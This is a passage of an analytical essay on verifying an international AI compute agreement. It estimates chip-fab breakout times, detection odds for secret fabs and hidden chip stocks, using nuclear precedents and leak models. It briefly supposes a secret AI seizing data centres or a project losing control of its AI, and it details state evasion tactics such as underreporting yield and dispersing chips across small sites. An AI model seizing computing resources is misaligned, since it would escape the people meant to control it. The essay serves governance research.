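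Epoch AI expects Nvidia, whose chips TSMC makes, to produce 23 million H100-equivalents in 2026. At that rate, making 100,000 would take less than two days and making a million would take 16. A 3 nm line making phone chips would still need around seven months to deliver its first AI processors, but could then start enough wafers for 100,000 in a day and a million in a week. A TSMC fab restarted from storage would probably take as long as a Chinese one to produce its first chips. SemiAnalysis' *The Great AI Silicon Shortage* reports that 3 nm wafers and memory are both in short supply, so here too the fastest times depend on taking both from other customers.

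These figures heavily favour the United States, provided that Taiwan keeps supplying wafers and South Korea keeps supplying HBM. Without Taiwan, the United States would still have TSMC's first fab in Arizona, which could start more than 20,000 wafers a month, enough for a million H100-equivalents in about two months. Chinese negotiators would therefore have more reason to worry about an American breakout than American negotiators would about a Chinese one.

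### Stockpiled dies and half-finished wafers

A state with a stock of finished dies would not have to wait for its fabs. If it had stored 200,000 good 7 nm dies and 500,000 HBM stacks, it would only need to package them to get 100,000 H100-equivalents. Packaging might take one or two months, even if the state's fabs made only phone chips. The dies would come from 10,000 wafers, which would fit in 400 standard 25-wafer boxes.

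Huawei has already relied on such a stockpile. Patel and colleagues reported in 2024 that Huawei had got around TSMC's customer checks by obtaining wafers through two linked Chinese companies, Bitmain and Sophgo. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei bought roughly $500 million of 7 nm wafers through Sophgo. SemiAnalysis calls the stockpile a "die bank" and estimates that it held more than 2.9 million Ascend dies.

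Wccftech's *China's Huawei Can Make ~750,000 Advanced AI Chips Despite US Sanctions* reports a lower count from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank. The center's government sources said TSMC had made more than two million of the dies, enough for a million 910C processors with two dies each, but its industry sources said only about 75 percent survived packaging. At that rate, two million to 2.9 million dies would yield roughly 600,000 to 900,000 H100-equivalents. SMIC would have had to start about 90,000 wafers to make 2.9 million good dies itself.

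The dies were useful only because Huawei also had high-bandwidth memory (HBM). SemiAnalysis estimates that China obtained 13 million HBM stacks, enough for 1.6 million 910Cs. Samsung shipped seven million of those stacks in the month between the US announcing export controls in December 2024 and enforcing them. SemiAnalysis expected the imported memory to run out around the end of 2025, leaving some of SMIC's dies without any. Epoch AI expects Huawei to use it up in 2026. If governments negotiated an AI agreement in public, chipmakers would have much longer than a month to stockpile.

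Wafers still in production are another reserve. At Huawei's estimated 2026 rate, SMIC's fabs would at any moment hold enough unfinished AI wafers for about 290,000 H100-equivalents, which SMIC could finish over the next four months. Engineers could also store some wafers after building the transistors but before adding the wiring. If the wiring takes half the cycle time, this would save two months. Half-finished phone wafers cannot be turned into AI chips, because their first layers fix the position of every transistor.

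A declared fab could build up a secret reserve of AI chip dies by underreporting its yield. Suppose it starts 7,300 AI wafers a month and tells inspectors that 22 percent of the dies work, when 32 percent do. It could then hide about six good dies from each wafer. After a year, it would have enough for around 280,000 H100-equivalents, if it also had the memory. Inspectors would need to test discarded dies or watch staff destroy them.

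### Iran's one-year breakout time

The best-known attempt to set a breakout time in a treaty is the 2015 nuclear deal between Iran and six other countries. American officials estimated that before the deal Iran could break out in two or three months, and they wanted to extend this to at least a year for the deal's first ten years. They counted the time Iran would need to make enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb, about 25 kilograms of uranium-235. Building the bomb itself would have taken longer, and they didn't include that time.

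Negotiators could work backwards from that amount. They limited the number of centrifuges Iran could use for enrichment to 5,060 and its stock of low-enriched uranium to 300 kilograms. The stock mattered because most of the work of reaching weapons grade goes into the first few percent of enrichment. A store of AI dies shortens a breakout in much the same way:

breakout time = fixed delay + (chips wanted − chips in stock) ÷ monthly output

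Negotiators could use this calculation to limit fab capacity. If an agreement let a state keep 7 nm phone-chip lines but had to ensure a year's warning before the state had 100,000 new H100-equivalents, the fixed delay would provide seven months of that warning. Making the 10,000 wafers needed would have to take at least another five months, so the lines' combined capacity could be at most 2,000 wafers a month, a thirtieth of SemiAnalysis's forecast for SMIC. For a million H100-equivalents, the limit would be 20,000 wafers a month.

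Even the looser limit would be hard to agree on. *China's #2 chipmaker reportedly starts 7nm production* (heise online) reports that another Chinese company, Hua Hong, could be making several thousand 7 nm wafers a month by the end of 2026. That output alone would exceed the 2,000.

The comparison with Iran is less helpful for deciding how many chips count as a breakout, because every additional AI chip has some use. With 100,000 H100s, a country could reach the training limit in MIRI's draft treaty in about seven hours. But if other countries were still running clusters of a million H100s, 100,000 more might make little difference.

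Unlike weapons-grade uranium, chips also wear out. If chips lasted five years, a state making 500,000 H100-equivalents a year could never have more than about 2.5 million in use. An agreement that stopped all chip production would gradually reduce the stock available at the start of a breakout, so a breakout would depend increasingly on fabs.

Iran exceeded the limits in its nuclear deal after the United States withdrew in 2018. In July 2024 Antony Blinken, then the American secretary of state, estimated Iran's breakout time at one or two weeks. A limit on fab capacity would have the same weakness if a state could buy more machines after an agreement ended.

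### Ways to lengthen breakout time

Article VI of MIRI's draft treaty presumes approval for sales of AI chips between members, but not for sales of chipmaking machines. The drafters reason that chips last only a few years, while the machines can produce chips for many years. They worry that a country might join, use its membership to build up a chip industry and then withdraw.

This makes the most sense for countries that have few advanced fabs. It would do little to lengthen China's breakout time, because SMIC already has the machines. It would hurt toolmakers and countries that want their own fabs for ordinary purposes, and some of those countries might refuse to join because of it.

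The essay *Systematically dismantle the AI compute supply chain* proposes eliminating advanced AI chips and the factories that make them. A state that destroyed its 7 nm scanners but kept the building would have to replace them. The earlier estimate for China to build its own was 4 to 12 years, compared with 16 to 30 months to restart a fab whose machines were in storage.

Storing the machines is easier to reverse than destroying them, which could make it more acceptable to governments that doubt an agreement will last. Inspectors could seal the stored machines, so that removing them would alert other states more than a year before the first new chips were made. Destruction gives more time but makes any hidden chips more valuable. A secret cluster of 100,000 H100s would matter little beside millions of declared chips, but it might be one of the largest clusters left if nobody could make new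 chips.

*Putting data centres within reach.* A longer breakout time for fabs helps little if the state already has millions of chips at home. AI Futures Project's Plan A deals with this by arranging the data centres so that either side can destroy the other's chips if it accepts losing its own. A state that broke out would then probably lose its existing chips and have to rely on its fabs, unless the other side could destroy those too.

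The arrangement is meant to offset a danger that Plan A creates. Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* argues that if the deal collapsed, the race to superintelligence would be much faster and more dangerous than if the deal had never existed. Forethought considers this a small drawback for someone who thinks disaster is almost certain without Plan A, but a large one for someone who expects a shortage of computing power to keep progress slow anyway.

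*Threatening attack.* Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) propose a form of deterrence called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, in which states sabotage any rival that makes an aggressive bid to dominate AI. They compare it to nuclear deterrence. Unlike the other measures, it needs no treaty. It could also stop a breakout partway, since the seven months before new chips arrive would give rivals time to disable a fab. But an attack on a fab wouldn't affect the chips already in data centres. It could also start a war between nuclear powers, so the state breaking out might doubt that its rivals would attack.

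### The cost to ordinary chips

The main objection to closing or shrinking fabs is that they also make chips for phones, computers and cars. TSMC processes about 1.3 million wafers a month across all its nodes, according to heise online. Its 3 and 2 nm lines will make up about a fifth of that by the end of 2026, and many of those wafers are for phones and computers.

Spare capacity is also scarce. SMIC's fabs ran at 93.7 percent of capacity in the second quarter of 2026 and Hua Hong's at 102.8 percent, according to Tom's Hardware's *SMIC posts record $3B quarter and hikes wafer prices*. Closing fabs in these conditions would raise prices well beyond the AI industry.

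An agreement could close only the advanced lines. SMIC shipped the equivalent of about 430,000 full-sized wafers a month in that quarter. If it really had 60,000 wafers a month of capacity at 7 nm and below, closing those lines would remove about a seventh of its output. Most car and industrial chips use older processes and would be unaffected. Phones would be affected more, since chips made with older processes would drain their batteries faster.

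But the older lines would still have machines that can make AI chips. At the exposure counts used earlier, 40 immersion scanners could process 300,000 wafers a month at 28 nm, or 60,000 at 7 nm. To switch from 28 nm to 7 nm, a state would also need other machines, and engineers who knew the finer process. Even so, a state that closed only its 7 nm lines would be much closer to a breakout than one that destroyed its scanners.

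Another reply is that AI itself causes part of the shortage. In *SMIC’s Q3 net profit more than doubles as domestic chip substitution accelerates*, Ma (2026) reports that SMIC's co-chief executive, Zhao Haijun, said demand for AI-related power, memory and controller chips had grown faster than expected. These are supporting chips, not AI processors. An agreement that limited new data centres would free some capacity for other customers, though that capacity wouldn't replace a closed 3 nm line for phone chips.

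States could also keep the fabs open and ban only AI processors, which inspectors can recognise by their HBM and their large blocks of circuits for matrix multiplication. But a state that left the agreement with a chip design ready would have its first new AI chips after about seven months.

The need for ordinary chips is also a reason for a state not to break out. SemiAnalysis argued in 2025 that SMIC could easily give up making phone chips because Chinese phone makers such as Xiaomi and Oppo bought theirs from TSMC. After a breakout, TSMC would probably stop supplying them, so every wafer SMIC switched to AI would mean fewer chips for Chinese phones. A government might accept that shortage for a few months, but it would be harder to accept for the two years it could take to make a million H100-equivalents with Chinese memory.

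Limiting HBM would do less harm to ordinary users, because nearly all of it goes into AI processors. SemiAnalysis reported in 2025 that CXMT had not yet installed the machines needed to convert its ordinary memory lines to HBM. A ban on those machines could therefore delay a breakout without closing any phone-chip lines. A state could still use slower memory, as Huawei has, though Huawei's chip with that memory has only half the memory bandwidth of the 910C.

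## Whether the chips would come before the fab was found

A state gains from a secret fab only if the fab makes enough chips before another state finds and stops it. That depends on the fab's schedule and the chance of discovery, and there is much less evidence about the chance of discovery than about the schedule.

### The chance of staying hidden

Suppose that other states have the same chance, h, of finding a hidden fab in every year that it exists. Then

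chance of staying hidden for T years = (1 − h)^T

If h is 20 percent, the fab has an 80 percent chance of staying undetected for one year, 64 percent for two and about 33 percent for five.

The 7 nm line with diverted machines and 5,000 wafer starts a month would reach 100,000 H100-equivalents in month 57 and a million in month 69. To find how many chips it would make on average before discovery, multiply each month's output by the chance that the fab is still hidden, then add up the months:

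expected chips = sum of [output in month m × (1 − h)^(m/12)]

| Yearly chance of discovery | Still hidden at 100,000 H100-equivalents | Still hidden at 1 million | Average number made by month 69 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 78% | 74% | 820,000 |
| 10% | 61% | 55% | 620,000 |
| 20% | 35% | 28% | 340,000 |
| 30% | 18% | 13% | 170,000 |
| 40% | 9% | 5% | 76,000 |

The averages assume that the state has enough memory for a million processors and that discovery stops production at once. Individual outcomes would vary widely, with most projects producing either no chips or a great many. If the chance of detection is 20 percent a year, other states have a 63 percent chance of finding the fab before it finishes its first production wafers. If they don't, the fab makes about 37,000 H100-equivalents in its first month of output and more than 80,000 a month a year later.

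The longer the project takes, the more likely it is to be found before it reaches its goal. If the chance of detection is 20 percent a year, a three-year project has a 51 percent chance of staying hidden until then, and a seven-year project has a 21 percent chance. The longest estimate for a 7 nm fab with home-made scanners is 15 years, which lowers the chance to 4 percent unless the state waits to start building until the scanners are nearly ready.

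A smaller fab takes longer to make the same number of chips but is probably harder to find. The line with 1,000 wafer starts a month would reach 100,000 H100-equivalents in month 67. It would have the same 35 percent chance as the larger line of reaching that total before being found if its yearly risk of detection were 17 percent instead of 20. A risk that low seems likely because the smaller line needs little more than a third of the machines and staff, and a patient government might well prefer it.

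The risk of discovery would also change during the project. The main signs of a secret fab are deliveries of special machines and chemicals, heavy, steady use of power and water, unusual exhaust and waste water, scanners missing from other fabs, and engineers who have left their usual jobs. Some of these signs appear only once the machines arrive. If the risk were 10 percent a year for the first three years and 30 percent a year after that, the fab would have a 39 percent chance of reaching month 57 undetected, the same as with a constant risk of 18 percent a year.

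### How long other secret facilities lasted

Nobody has measured h for a chip fab. One way to estimate it is to look at how long other secret facilities existed before outsiders found them.

| Project | Start | Exposure | Years hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uranium enrichment plant at Natanz, Iran | about 2000 | August 2002, by an Iranian opposition group | 2 |
| Underground enrichment plant at Fordow, Iran | 2007, by Iran's account | September 2009, by American, British and French leaders | 2 |
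| Nuclear reactor in eastern Syria | about 2001 | early 2007, by Israeli intelligence | 6 |
| Huawei's network of fabs | about 2021 | August 2023, by an American trade group | 2 |
| EUV prototype in Shenzhen | 2019, when recruiting began | December 2025, by Reuters | 6 |

That makes five discoveries in 18 years of hiding. If the risk is constant, it follows that

h = 1 − e^(−discoveries ÷ years hidden)

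which gives about 24 percent a year.

This figure is probably too high because the table leaves out facilities that are still secret, which would add years of hiding without adding a discovery. Two such projects, each ten years old, would lower h to 12 percent. One known programme also lasted much longer than any in the table. The Soviet Union developed biological weapons through Biopreparat from the mid-1970s, in violation of a treaty, and Western governments learned the programme's true scale only after a senior scientist defected in 1989. Adding Biopreparat to the table lowers the estimate to 17 percent, though that treaty had no inspectors.

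Another bias works in the opposite direction, because intelligence agencies often know about a site before the public does. American officials said in 2009 that they had been following Fordow for years. If agencies typically learned of these projects in half the time the public did, h would be 43 percent.

The cases also differ from a secret fab. Foreign governments were already watching Iran's nuclear activities closely. Huawei bought machines from foreign companies and was trying to get around export rules, which takes much less secrecy than hiding a building from spies. The Shenzhen laboratory is a closer match, since its staff used false names, but it held only one machine, while a fab would hold dozens or hundreds.

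None of the three nuclear sites had made weapons material when outsiders exposed it, but the Syrian reactor was nearly finished. A fab on the example's schedule could have made a million H100-equivalents in the same six years. Five cases are too few to tell whether the yearly risk of discovery is 10 percent or 30 percent.

### What leaks suggest

A secret fab would employ hundreds of people, any of whom might talk. Grimes (2016), in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, built a mathematical model of how the number of people who share a secret affects its chance of surviving. One leak is enough to expose the secret in this model, whether it is deliberate or an accident. If each of N people has a chance p of leaking it in any year, the chance of exposure within t years is

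L = 1 − e^(−t × [1 − (1 − p)^N])

Grimes estimated p from three exposed American secrets, assuming that each had reached at least a 50 percent chance of exposure by the time it came out.

| Secret | People | Years | Chance of a leak per person per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM, the NSA's internet surveillance programme | 30,000 | 6 | 4.1 in a million |
| Tuskegee study, in which health officials withheld treatment from Black men with syphilis | 6,700 | 25 | 4.2 in a million |
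| Unsound forensic work at the FBI | 500 | 6 | 245 in a million |

The larger secret line, with a staff of 1,250, would have a 0.5 percent chance of a leak each year at the lowest rate and a 23 percent chance at the highest. Builders would add to the risk. If about 2,600 people, including trainees, knew of the project during 30 months of construction, and 1,250 knew after that, the chance of a leak by month 57 would be between 3 and 81 percent.

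A range that wide is of little use for choosing h. Grimes concluded that secrets shared by 1,000 people or more quickly become untenable, but at the lowest rate, 4.1 leaks per million people a year, a secret shared by 1,000 people would take about 170 years to reach a 50% chance of exposure.

The rates depend heavily on who is counted. For PRISM, Grimes used the NSA's entire staff, although far fewer people would have known of the programme. For Tuskegee, he used the modern staff of the whole US Public Health Service. He deliberately chose high numbers to make the estimates favour secrecy, so the true rates could be much higher. The FBI's rate also depends on the starting date. Counting from 1932, when its laboratory opened, instead of 1992 would cut the rate by more than 90%.

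The formula also wrongly multiplied time by the current rate of leaks, which works only if the number of people stays the same. When participants died or left, the formula let the chance that the secret had already come out fall, which is impossible. Readers noted in PLOS ONE's *Reader Comments* (2016) that statisticians had published models for changing risks in 1972. *Correction* (Grimes, 2016) replaced the product with a sum of the risk over time. The estimates for a constant number of people did not change, but a fab's builders leave when its operators arrive, so the figure of 3 to 81 percent uses the corrected formula.

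Oddly, even the corrected formula caps the chance of exposure within a year at 63 percent, however many people know, because the part in square brackets can't exceed 1. This cap makes little difference for 1,250 people but would matter for a very large project.

A more basic criticism is that Grimes could study only secrets that came out. Skepchick's *No, Scientists Didn’t Disprove Conspiracy Theories with Math* compares this to judging all toupees by the ones people notice. Hagen (2022), in *Do Conspiracies Tend to Fail?*, makes the same objection and adds that many conspiracies need only temporary secrecy. A secret fab, for example, might need to stay hidden for only five years. Hagen also notes that leaks often fail to convince anyone. Such disbelief would help a cheater less under an agreement, because inspectors could follow up a rumour that newspapers would ignore.

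The people involved might also know too little to expose the fab. Some builders might believe they were working on an ordinary electronics plant, and the state could keep teams apart, as the Shenzhen project does. But an agreement could raise p by rewarding whistleblowers and protecting them abroad.

Leaks are only one way to find a fab. If the other methods work independently, the combined risk is

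h = 1 − (1 − chance of a leak) × (1 − chance of discovery by other means)

If two independent means of detection each had a 10 percent chance of finding the fab, the chance that at least one would find it is 19 percent. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* suggests two other means. Investigators could trace a secret AI project's spending on raw materials and parts, and they could track the hundreds to thousands of experts it would need. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that even small covert fabs would be easier to find than the hidden data centres an agreement would have to address.

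A yearly detection risk of 10 to 30 percent is a reasonable guess from this evidence, with 20 percent as the central estimate. Across that range, the 7 nm project has an 18 to 61 percent chance of reaching 100,000 H100-equivalents before other states find it.

### Hiding chips that already exist

A state might avoid the risk of building a fab by hiding some of the chips it already has. Several groups have estimated how many chips could stay outside an agreement, though they measure different things.

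| Estimate | H100-equivalents | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| A researcher at MIRI | 10,000–500,000 | Chips that inspectors would miss under its draft treaty |
| AI Futures Project | 0.1–1.4% of the world's stock | Chips China could divert if it began a year before Plan A |
| Koopmanschap and Barten | about 1 million | Chips that may have no traceable owner |
| Epoch AI | 290,000–1.6 million | Chips smuggled into China through 2025 |

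MIRI acknowledges that its figure is a guess. It includes chips that owners hide beforehand and ordinary graphics processors that they modify for AI. The guess amounts to between 0.05 and 2.5 percent of the world's stock, if that stock is about 20 million H100-equivalents, as it was at the end of 2025.

AI Futures Project estimates, with 80 percent confidence, that China could obtain between 200,000 and 2.8 million H100-equivalents without giving the United States unambiguous evidence of cheating. The range is based on its scenario's total of about 200 million H100-equivalents in the world at the start of 2029, and assumes that both the Chinese diversion and the American monitoring are competent. The claim in Astral Codex Ten that governments could trace 98.5 percent of chips matches the upper end of the range.

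Koopmanschap and Barten use data linking 15.7 million of 20.2 million chips to the companies that own them. They expect investigators could trace most of the other 4.5 million, and treat the million or so that would remain untraced as a rough upper bound on the size of the largest hidden cluster. The bound is loose because those chips probably have many owners.

Epoch AI's estimate suggests that much chip smuggling can go undetected. Public allegations cover nearly 300,000 smuggled or missing H100-equivalents, almost 90 percent of them in two cases. Epoch AI assumed that investigators had detected about a quarter of all diversion, with a range of 10 to 80 percent, based partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud. This gave a median of 530,000 H100-equivalents. As a check, it estimated sales from the number of Chinese dealers and the size of their orders, which gave a median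 of 700,000.

But selling these smuggled chips is legal inside China, and many of them are not hidden there. An agreement could require their owners to declare them. Scher and colleagues propose that governments require reports of every cluster larger than 16 H100s, check distributors' sales records and interview technicians who know how to build data centres. Epoch AI's number is better evidence of how many chips can evade export controls than of how many could evade inspectors who have a government's cooperation.

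Secretly made chips could also be found through the data centre that runs them. Koopmanschap and Barten report that one image classifier found every data centre in its sample above 10 megawatts (roughly the demand of 10,000 H100s) and missed all four below that size. A 10-megawatt site needs large cooling towers, which look out of place on a building of about 2,000 square metres. A 1-megawatt site has cooling equipment like that of a hospital or supermarket, and a 0.1-megawatt site fits in a shipping container.

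A state could therefore divide 100,000 H100-equivalents among 100 small sites, but it would have trouble training one model across all of them, and each site would add staff who might talk. It could instead build one well-disguised site. Baker and colleagues concede that some detection methods would work less well on data centres that are under water or have strong security, though suppliers of specialised equipment might help reveal them. A state would face the same problems hiding chips from a secret fab, and discovery of the data centre could expose a fab that nobody had noticed.

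### How wear changes the comparison

Hidden chips are available on the first day, but they wear out, and there is little public data on how fast. IFP notes that AI chips have typically been used to train frontier models for about four years, but companies retire them because better ones appear. Under an agreement that halted new chips, a state would keep using old ones until they broke.

If a fifth of the working chips failed each year, a hidden stock of 300,000 H100-equivalents would shrink to about 104,000 by month 57, when the secret fab would have made its first 100,000. If a tenth failed each year, 182,000 would be left. The state could slow the decline by storing some chips as spares, since they probably last longer when switched off.

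Now suppose that a fifth of the chips fail each year, and that inspectors have a 10 percent chance each year of finding the hidden chips and a 20 percent chance of finding the fab. On average, the hidden chips would provide more than four times as much computing as the fab's chips over the first 69 months, because they would start work almost five years earlier. If inspectors were as likely to find the hidden chips as the fab, the hidden chips would still provide more than three times as much. A state that wants uncounted chips soon would clearly do better to hide existing ones than to build a fab.

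Later on, the fab compares better with hidden chips. By month 69, the hidden stock would have shrunk to about 83,000 chips, while a fab that was still undiscovered could have made a million if it had ten times the memory stockpile in the example.

A state could combine hidden chips for the first years with a small fab to replace the ones that fail. If a fifth failed each year, keeping 300,000 H100-equivalents running would take 60,000 new ones a year. Even the line with 1,000 wafer starts a month could make about twice that many once its yield had improved. The replacements would use 300,000 memory stacks a year, so the memory stockpile would still limit how long the state could keep making them.

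### Whether the hidden chips would matter

AI Futures Project considers a secret project a fairly small danger under Plan A. Computing power is a main driver of AI progress, and declared developers would have far more of it. In one branch of its scenario, a secret Chinese project has about 500,000 H100-equivalents. Declared AI researchers have half of the world's 200 million, or 200 times as many. A secret fab that added a million would still leave the secret project far behind.

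This reasoning depends on declared chips staying in use. If an agreement froze the world's stock at 20 million H100-equivalents, a million hidden ones would equal 5 percent of it. If governments dismantled most declared chips, the hidden share would be far larger. A member of AI Futures Project has acknowledged that even 100,000 hidden chips might then give a real advantage if governments spent years failing to agree on how to restart AI development.

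One supporter of dismantling the supply chain replies that governments frightened enough to destroy their own chip industries might not want to build dangerous AI in secret. He also thinks espionage would have a better than 70 percent chance of exposing such a project, and that other states would probably then bomb it. If the chance of exposure were 20 percent a year, the cumulative chance would take about five and a half years to reach 70 percent. He adds that a secret AI would find few data centres or robots to take over in a world that had dismantled them, whereas under Plan A it could try to seize a share of a huge declared stock.

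The first of these replies is the weakest. A government can fear AI in general and still think it would be safer with a small lead, especially if it suspects a rival of cheating. The last is stronger, because turning a clever model into military or economic power would take factories and more chips, and other states could see those. But it does not address the danger that the secret project loses control of its AI.

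Better algorithms would let a secret project do more with each chip. If it found methods that needed a tenth of the computation, its 100,000 H100s could do what a million do today. It might get these methods from declared researchers, since Plan A requires AI companies to publish their research. AI Futures Project therefore wants declared developers to progress mainly by adding chips, which would not help a secret project.

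A hidden stock of chips could also support the search for such methods. Researchers at MIRI cite an early study in which about two-thirds of recent AI innovations needed less computing power than 16 H100s provide. Testing those innovations on large models takes much more.

How much a hidden stock matters also depends on what the agreement forbids. Koopmanschap and Barten list proposals with strict training limits of 10²⁴, 10²⁵ and 10²⁷ operations. The table shows how long hidden clusters would take to reach each limit at 40 percent of their peak speed.

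| Limit on training | 10,000 H100-equivalents | 100,000 | 1 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ operations | 3 days | 7 hours | 42 minutes |
| 10²⁵ | 29 days | 3 days | 7 hours |
| 10²⁷ | 8 years | 10 months | 29 days |

Under MIRI's limit of 10²⁴, even the low end of its guess at the number of hidden chips would be enough for a serious violation, so a secret fab would add little that a cheater needed. Under a limit of 10²⁷, a cheater with 10,000 H100-equivalents would need years to break the rule, and a secret fab could cut that to weeks. A secret fab is therefore most dangerous when the limit is high, nearly all existing chips have been found, and the agreement lasts long enough for the rest to wear out.

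### What discovery buys

If other states have a 20 percent chance of finding the fab each year, there is a 49 percent chance that they find it in the first 36 months, before the cleanroom is ready for machines. They would then have at least 21 months to respond before the line could reach 100,000 H100-equivalents. There is a 17 percent chance that they find it between months 36 and 57, which leaves less time, and a 35 percent chance that they find it later or never.

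They would also have to act in that time. Israel destroyed the Syrian reactor about six months after obtaining evidence of it. Iran's plant at Fordow, by contrast, began enriching uranium more than two years after Western leaders exposed it. Delay would matter even more once a fab was working. If other states discovered the line in month 63 and took six months to stop it, by agreement or by force, it could make another 500,000 H100-equivalents in the meantime.

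Finding the fab would not recover chips that had already left it. Inspectors could use the fab's records and wafer consumption to estimate how many had left. They would then have to search for the data centres, and the state would have had time to move the chips.

The prospect of discovery might stop a government from trying. With a 35 percent chance of success, building the fab makes sense only if the chips are worth almost twice as much to the government as it would lose by being caught. That loss could range from sanctions to an attack, so whether the government is deterred depends on how other states are likely to respond and how well they can search.

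A government already caught might decide it had little left to lose and openly switch its declared fabs to AI chips too. The other states might then have seven months or less before converted phone-chip lines added to the secret fab's output.
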